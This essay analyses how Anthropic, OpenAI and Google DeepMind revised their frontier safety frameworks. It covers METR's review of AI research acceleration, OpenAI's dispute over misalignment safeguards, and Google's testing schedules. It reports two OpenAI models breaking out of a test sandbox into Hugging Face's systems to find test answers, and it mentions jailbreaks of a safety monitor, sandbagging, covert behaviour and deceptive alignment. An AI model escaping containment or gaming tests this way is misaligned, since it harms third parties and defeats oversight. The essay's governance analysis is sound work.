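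In its first Risk Report, later that month, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility that had become the important one by summer.

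### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, one week after the latest change to the threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It concluded that it had not met the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

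The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, the measures expected to change before overall capabilities do, implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

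In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but few readers would guess from it that the figure could be so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons to withhold the underlying data, but it's hard to see how saying "roughly two" would have helped a competitor.

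### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published two reports on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

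METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and progress on messier work may differ. METR said it was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR used Anthropic's version, AECI, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, that interval would correspond to annual growth of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The index does not measure effective compute, so this conversion is only an illustration of how imprecise an estimate from even a year of data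 can be.

The result also depends on how one analyses the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

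The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On these figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9), which seems enough to count as a substantial part of the doubling.

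Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a technique that makes AI research faster is dangerous if careless developers use it. But it also gives Anthropic reason to withhold more of the evidence as it gets closer to the danger.

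The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looks back at the August decision. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

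Cotra went further after comparing the assessment with the scaling policy, and it seemed to her that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version. She considered evidence up to October, so she may be right even if most of the researchers were right about July.

### Three versions of a warning to investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and US law required it to describe the risks of its business to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until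 afterwards.

In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic removed the statement about current models and announced that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

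The admission about the past is the plainest evidence in the history of this threshold. Anthropic did not tell investors which acceleration it had missed, but the speedup that METR dates from October 2025 is an obvious candidate. Anthropic may have been candid because investors can sue a company that presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised, whereas nobody can sue in the same way over a vague sentence in a voluntary safety policy. Sceptics also have reason to be cautious about the announcement of 10 November, since claiming that its AI is about to improve itself helps a company sell shares. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, raises this possibility but argues that regulators should take the warning seriously anyway. A marketing motive does not easily explain the admission, because a company does not attract investors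 by confessing that it missed an acceleration in its own research.

One day before the determination, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic prevented it from discussing.

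### Whether the warning came in time

Anthropic needed this threshold to give early warning, and there is a good case that it failed to. The company says it recognised at least one acceleration only afterwards. Part of the reason is that a new model's scores reflect research done months earlier, and evaluators need several models to establish a trend. They therefore can't see that the pace of progress has doubled until some time after it has.

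Even a short delay matters at that pace. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would have risen about fourfold in that time. The 2024 rules required a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold rise.

Vague wording contributed to the delay. Between February and July, Anthropic twice had to clarify what it meant by a doubling, and the July version made the threshold harder to meet just before the date of the August assessment. Each clarification fixed a real fault, and there is no evidence that Anthropic timed the July change to avoid finding that it had met the threshold. But a company should settle what a threshold means before it is close to meeting it.

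Anthropic's defenders can point out that the threshold did trigger a warning, and did so before the company considered any existing model to have met it. Because the threshold includes a doubling that Anthropic "expects", the company could act before slower indicators showed the change, and it did so in November. The threshold also gave METR a specific claim to check. Anthropic had not yet classified any model as highly capable, so it was not obliged to admit METR unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust had asked for the review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), usually a severe critic of the company, credited it for allowing the investigation, although he wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

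The defence is convincing on whether the company's claims were scrutinised, but weaker on whether outsiders were warned. METR started work only in August, about ten months after the pace increased, and found that the public account understated the acceleration. An outsider reading the August report would have learned that the company was below the threshold, but not that the company had said in its private report that it was plausibly above.

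Restoring the October 2024 rule, under which staff had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, would have helped more than a better definition. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated the AI research threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is. An estimate of just under 2, with a real chance that the true figure was higher, would have triggered the older rule. Under the newer one, the company could acknowledge that doubt and still report that the threshold had not been met.

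Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than it used to, which may have made the November determination easier. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would describe dangers more openly once doing so no longer forced it to pause. It did, although the share offering gave it another reason to be open. At the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and central logs of all critical AI development, which it will search with AI for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. None of this requires Anthropic to stop, and its promise to delay if it is ahead is unlikely to apply while its rivals are so close behind.

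It isn't clear whether Anthropic now has a "highly capable" model under its own rules. That label applies to individual models, but the company declared the threshold met because of its overall pace and models still to come. Whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report also depends on that label. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

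The episode gives mixed evidence for the insider-knowledge claim. People outside the companies had underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Public models alone gave little sign of a lasting change, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. So inside information mattered a great deal. But METR needed only eleven weeks of access to reach an estimate close to Anthropic's private one, and the people who trained the models had missed an earlier acceleration.

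IT之家 reports from the 2 November filing that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The company may amend its policy again to ensure that people remain in control of the process. Such a rule would limit what Anthropic lets its models do, so following it would not require the company to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help.

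## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the 2023 draft to disputes over the 2025 version

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research gradually, while OpenAI left its first Preparedness Framework unchanged for 16 months and then replaced nearly all of it at once. In the December 2023 beta, OpenAI tried to grade every danger on the same scale and measure how far its safeguards lowered the grade. It abandoned that method in April 2025 with version 2. Ten months later, OpenAI and its critics publicly disagreed about what one line of version 2 required.

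### Two scores for every danger

The beta covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each low, medium, high or critical, and called its dividing lines "speculative". In persuasion, a model rated low if its writing was about as convincing as a poor article, and medium if it matched a typical newspaper opinion piece. It rated high if it matched someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In autonomy, a medium model could complete a small freelance job online. A critical one could survive and copy itself with little instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely alone.

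Every model received two scores in each category. For the first, evaluators tested the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. For the second, they ran the same tests with the safeguards in place. If the first score was high, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft. OpenAI could release the model only if the second score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

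A forecast could be enough to stop training. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and calculate that its successor will pose a critical cybersecurity risk when it finishes training in six months. OpenAI then stops work on the successor until it can bring the model's score with safeguards down to high.

OpenAI promised to run its tests as often as necessary, including after every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's interval at the time was a fourfold increase. Effective compute doubles about every ten weeks at the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic later estimated. OpenAI also promised to record the results in a frequently updated scorecard, have independent auditors check them, and hold safety drills at least once a year. Most of the tests were still to come, and the sample scorecard contained placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" for the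 results.

### What OpenAI carried out

The rule against releasing models rated above medium risk never blocked a release because, according to OpenAI, no model needed safeguards before version 2 of the framework. OpenAI therefore complied with the rule but learned nothing about whether it worked.

In April 2025 OpenAI listed six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which it had published its findings, although it had not promised a public scorecard in the beta. These reports described models at release, whereas in the beta OpenAI had planned a running record. Outsiders cannot check whether the company tested at every doubling of effective compute, because it does not publish that figure for its models.

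In the changelog of version 2, OpenAI admitted that the low and medium grades "were not operationally involved" in its work, and that retesting a model with its safeguards on was a "flawed approach". The unused grades did little harm, since the release rule only required staff to tell high from everything below it. The retesting was a more serious mistake because the release rule depended on it. OpenAI also gave the safety drills a lower priority, without saying whether it had ever held one.

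### Twelve changes and their reasons

| Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four grades | Only High and Critical | Low and medium played no practical part |
| Persuasion as a tracked risk | Left to other company policies | Does not meet the criteria for inclusion |
| No fixed criteria for tracking a risk | Five criteria | To set priorities for advance preparation |
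| Model autonomy as one category | Self-improvement tracked, the rest under research | Different risks, some of them poorly understood |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons tracked | Under research | Full study requires classified information |
| Same tests repeated with safeguards on | A Safeguards Report | Repeating the tests was a flawed method |
| No competitor clause | A competitor clause with conditions | A careless rival could raise the overall risk |
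| Yearly safety drills | Lower priority | Continuous test attacks are more durable |
| Tests after each doubling of effective compute | Tests before each relevant release | None |
| Tests on models fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning that depends on users' access | None for the narrower scope |
| Independent audits of test results | Outside tests where OpenAI finds them warranted and feasible | None |
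| Critical hacking ability means exploits for all software | Exploits for many well-defended critical systems | None |

The last change made the framework stricter by lowering the threshold for Critical. Under the beta, a model counted as Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it said the model could do this across many well-protected systems. That fits version 2's wording but not the beta's. Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, so Astra might still have qualified under the beta.

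OpenAI gave no direct reason for dropping the doubling rule, but its introduction to version 2 suggests one. Advances in reasoning had allowed it to improve models without as much extra training, and it was releasing them more often. Effective compute is a poor trigger for testing if abilities can improve sharply while it barely increases. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that staff could run before every relevant release, and backed them with slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Because tests before release cannot catch a danger that appears during development, version 2 also relies on OpenAI's forecasts. If the company expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it chooses a point during development to test it.

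### Persuasion and other dangers that are hard to measure

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, with an identifiable path from the AI system to the damage. It must be measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, so nobody could repair the damage after noticing it.

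OpenAI decided that persuasion does not meet its criteria. It argued that many of the dangers need society-wide solutions, and that it could deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity seems unlikely, because in 2023 OpenAI had described persuasion at the "critical" level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Persuasion more likely fails the test of novelty, since propaganda is old, or the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, since influence usually builds slowly and opponents can answer it.

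The requirement that a risk be measurable has the widest effect. It is sensible in one way, because a threshold that nobody can test is unworkable, as Anthropic discovered with its safety buffer. But it also means that a danger can be grave and still go untracked because the tests are immature. OpenAI put five such abilities into new research categories, where it promises to study the threat and develop tests:

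- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
- help with nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified work. The 2023 beta rated a model that could survive and replicate on its own as critical, and OpenAI would have had to lower that score before developing the model further. Under Version 2, OpenAI plans to respond to the same ability by making replication a tracked category.

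Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with new definitions of the High and Critical levels. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance that took about 20 weeks in 2024 takes four. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace. However, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be moving without AI, while OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing progress with a fixed year.

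### The same model under two release rules

Retesting a model with its safeguards on does not reliably measure how well those safeguards work. The beta suggested that restricting a model to trusted users could be an effective safeguard, but this would not change the model's answers on a test, so it could not lower the second score. Monitoring that leads to bans for abusive customers does not affect the score either. Refusals, by contrast, can make the score too low, because a model that refuses every question scores low even if a simple jailbreak would bring the ability back.

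Under the beta, evaluators also had to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation. This meant a model couldn't lower its risk score just by refusing straightforward requests, but also that a single good jailbreak was enough to restore the pre-mitigation score.

Suppose evaluators find such a jailbreak in a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon. Its score after mitigation is high, so OpenAI cannot release it under the beta. Version 2 rates only the model's capability, which is High, and staff write a Safeguards Report on each way the harm could happen, the protections against it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the group decides that they do because monitoring would catch abusers in time, and senior management agrees,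 OpenAI can release the same model.

OpenAI first released a model with a High rating in July 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company warned in June that its models might soon reach that level for biological weapons, and then released ChatGPT Agent, which reached it. Safeguards might have lowered the model's rating to Medium under the 2023 beta framework, so the release alone does not show that the rules had become looser.

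GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is a closer match for the example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the AI monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the jailbreaks that the hired attackers found, but decided they were no reason to hold back the release because the model had other protections.

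Under a strict reading, the beta would probably have blocked that release if the model's ability before mitigation was really high, because evaluators could have used a known jailbreak to recover that ability. This is a good argument for version 2 as well as against it. Almost every model has some jailbreak, so the old rule might have stopped all releases above medium, even where an attacker would soon lose access. But version 2 sets no minimum for how well the other layers must work. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor missed about one in nine of the answers it should have caught, and roughly three-quarters of its alarms were false. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's management decide whether that is good enough.

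### Tests on fine-tuned models

Version 2 narrows the required testing of fine-tuned models. In the beta, evaluators had to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under Version 2, they must test a model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, together with the best available software tools. Any further fine-tuning should depend on how much access attackers will have, and OpenAI gives the example of a model whose weights it plans to release. In the changelog, OpenAI describes this change as "more detail" and doesn't mention that the requirement has shrunk.

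The difference matters because removing refusals shows only what a model can already do, while fine-tuning can also teach it something new, for example by training it on laboratory protocols. The narrower rule is reasonable if customers can reach the model only through OpenAI's servers and cannot fine-tune it. The rule also covers a later decision to offer customers fine-tuning, since that counts as a significant change that can require new tests.

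It doesn't account for thieves, who could fine-tune stolen weights regardless of what access OpenAI intended to give. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model is rated High, but a model that falls just short of that threshold in ordinary tests might reach it after fine-tuning, and nobody would know that it needed the stronger security. Anthropic had built its first rules around this same attacker. OpenAI partly allows for the problem by treating every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

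### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic introduced its own. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release could raise the danger to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less.

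To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and publish information to support that claim. OpenAI therefore cannot lower its safeguards secretly or simply match the rival's. But the least careful company can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be, because being more protective than a rival with hardly any safeguards may not require much.

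Another passage allows competitors' models to affect ordinary decisions, without those conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers evidence that includes the "baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because similar help was already available elsewhere. OpenAI would not have to announce that it had relaxed its safeguards, since formally it would have applied its normal standard.

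### Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz

Stein-Perlman, the critic who had examined Anthropic's 2024 edition, called version 2 "clearly better" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. He particularly welcomed the attention to models that misbehave while OpenAI's own staff are using them. The beta had only one sentence on that subject, which asked for dependable evidence that a critical model would not start dangerous tasks unless told to.

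He also found the new text underspecified and "totally inadequate", above all on misalignment. The sections on safeguards list promising methods but barely specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so he did not consider the framework much of a commitment. In a longer version of his comments, he criticised the High threshold for hacking, which a model reaches only if it can automate attacks or the discovery of weaknesses. He thought AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. He worried less about misuse in general, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, and people would probably notice small attacks before large ones.

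In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that the beta version exceeded his expectations, though he thought it was very vague and its critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that the framework depended on people honouring its spirit.

By those standards, the case for version 2 is weaker than Stein-Perlman's verdict suggests. OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for hacking, as Mowshowitz would have wanted, but raised the one for biology. In the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone at all to make a known weapon. Version 2 drops that condition, so the same model may be only High, and OpenAI could keep developing it. Version 2 also relies more on the company's good faith, because a panel's judgement has replaced the second score. That score was a bad measure, but outsiders could have seen when a model failed to meet it.

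### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

The rule about misbehaving models that Stein-Perlman had welcomed caused the dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and passed the marks the company had set on two other kinds of test. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it introduced the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

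Version 2 also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment in place for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model in this category, meaning extensive use by its own staff. The list of safeguards contains no other condition. In a neighbouring column on the danger, OpenAI writes that a model able to escape its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

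OpenAI read the qualification into the list of safeguards. On the day it first had to apply the rule, it wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards were necessary regardless of a model's autonomy. It said it had meant that they are necessary only when both abilities are present, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions.

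The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

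Version 2 contains evidence for both readings. In its table of research categories, a model with long-range autonomy needs a report on misalignment safeguards if it is also High in any tracked area, which suggests that OpenAI had the two conditions together in mind. But under the framework, one way to show that such safeguards are sufficient is to argue that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On that reading, OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report and can't use it as a reason not to write one. The critics' reading fits the rule's wording better, though OpenAI's account of the rule's purpose is plausible.

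A Safeguards Report on internal deployment would have been difficult to write. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had monitored internal use of its programming models for five months, but had checked actions only after they were taken. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for such a report. If the critics' reading was right, the company had failed to meet the requirement by its own assessment.

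The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one outside company's most demanding test. The model may well have fallen short of OpenAI's strict definition of long-range autonomy, which requires the ability to carry out a severe attack without direction, including deceiving people where necessary.

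OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently, though. It assumed that the model might be High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, reported low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. It also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any it had previously tested. OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments of this kind.

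OpenAI's lack of a good test matters more to the insider-knowledge claim than the vague sentence does. The company wrote a rule that, by the company's own reading, depended on an ability it had already set aside as too immature to track. Ten months later, it still could not measure that ability with confidence.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI had two clear opportunities to fix the wording. It had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, but it published no new version then. By then, the dispute was relevant to more than a specialist tool, because OpenAI had applied the High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to need them.

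The other opportunity came in May, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. The framework sorts dangers into three tiers and repeats much of version 2. Its second and third tiers for hacking use almost the same definitions as High and Critical. It does not mention long-range autonomy as a separate category or say when a High model needs safeguards against misalignment, so it left the disputed sentence unchanged. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight.

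The new framework does have tiers for loss of control, which measure autonomy and the ability to deceive. A model reaches the second tier if it roughly equals a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when OpenAI monitors its written reasoning. But OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for self-improvement. The document therefore describes the danger more fully than version 2 but sets no firm rule for it.

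In some respects the legal document goes further than the voluntary one. It counts an incident as severe if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while version 2 refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also brings back persuasion, now called harmful manipulation, though OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Lawmakers, who knew less about the models than the developers did, had made OpenAI address a danger that its own experts had taken off their list.

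OpenAI also designates the document as the framework that California's law requires. Critics would therefore probably find it harder to present a future breach of the Preparedness Framework alone as a violation of that law, although the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

### The first Critical model

Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI revealed in July. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that nobody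 could now deny their long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was reviewing the incident. Even Johnston saw room for doubt, because the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The models had used unknown flaws, but it was unclear whether these included the most serious kind, which give an attacker deep control of a computer.

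Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to both Astra and the July breach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

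Version 2 gave little guidance at this point, because it calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models but specifies none. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it designated Astra on 1 September under the old text. Pausing one training run, even the largest, also falls short of halting development, though version 2 does not specify whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough to require a halt.

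OpenAI had put off writing the hardest rules until it knew more about the models they would govern. That is a defensible way to avoid a guess like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, but it works only if the company writes the rules before it needs them. OpenAI had 16 months to do so. On 18 November, it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The practice includes sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model. The critics had asked for protections of this kind in February.

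## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind issued four editions of its framework in 23 months and explained fewer of its changes than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Only the fourth, version 3.1, comes with a list of what is new. For versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google published a blog post and a few footnotes, so readers have to compare the texts to find the other changes. In the table, "planned extension" marks additions of a kind Google had announced in advance.

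| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Google's reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (1.0) | "Regularly" (2.0), then before the first external release (3.0) | None | Unexplained |
| Halting work | "Put on hold", or add protocols such as better tests (1.0) | A plan "may involve" a hold (2.0), then no such passage (3.0) | None | Unexplained |
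| Self-copying models | A critical level (1.0) | Two levels for deceptive reasoning (2.0) | The new levels cover most of the danger | Misjudged |
| Security levels | Google's own scale, with no level assigned to any threshold (1.0) | A RAND level for each threshold (2.0) | To show where protection matters most | Planned extension |
| Size of the danger | Tenfold cheaper cyberattacks, doubled AI progress (2.0) | "Severe scale", "substantially accelerating" (3.0) | To identify the most critical threats | Vague |
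| Manipulation | Absent (2.0) | An exploratory critical level (3.0) | Builds on Google's research | Planned extension |
| Lesser dangers | No separate level (3.0) | Tracked Capability Levels (3.1) | To spot less extreme risks sooner | Misjudged, or an extension |
| Security against misuse | Level 2 (3.0) | Level 2+ (3.1) | To stop insiders and non-state attackers | Misjudged |

### A testing schedule with no margin

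In the first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's compute interval was a fourfold rise. Google DeepMind planned to design its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a Critical Capability Level.

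These numbers leave no time to run the tests. A model that narrowly avoids the alarm is just over a factor of six below the dangerous level, and by its next test it has grown sixfold and nearly reached that level. The buffer also covers growth in scale or fine-tuning, but not both together. Anthropic informally estimates that three months of improvements after training are worth a factor of 1.32, so a model just short of both triggers could reach about 7.9 times the last tested level (6 × 1.32), well beyond the sixfold buffer.

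In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said only that the company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". It still referred to a safety buffer but no longer gave the buffer's size. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced that version, does not mention the evaluation interval.

Since version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), the assessment schedule has depended on releases. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and under version 3.0 it had to repeat the assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 (2026) requires a repeat only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

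Google may have had good reasons for these changes. Four months before version 2.0, Anthropic had admitted that it could not predict a sixfold buffer with confidence, and Google faced the same forecasting problem. Google had also planned to implement version 1.0 by early 2025, so it may have dropped the schedule before following it. In February 2025, Google said it had applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, but it did not say how often it had tested them.

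Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is the one before external release. That timing suits dangers that come from customers better than dangers that arise inside the company, where staff may use a model for months before its release.

The passage on halting work also became weaker. Under version 1.0, if a model set off the alarm before its safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Version 3.0 has no such sentence, but its criteria for accepting risk include a weaker form of the rule. They allow further development of a model at a critical level if its security is adequate, which implies that Google should stop if it is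 not.

### From self-copying models to stealthy ones

One of the seven critical levels in version 1.0 covered autonomy. A model reached it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google treated this as a form of misuse, in which a malicious person sets such a model loose.

Google removed the level in version 2.0 and gave two reasons in a footnote. The first was that a new section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, covered most of the advanced danger. The second was that Google now thought the risk of people misusing such a model called for only modest security and no special safeguards on release. Anthropic had demoted the same ability four months earlier. The label "misjudged" fits this change, which is one of the few cases where Google explained how its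 view had changed.

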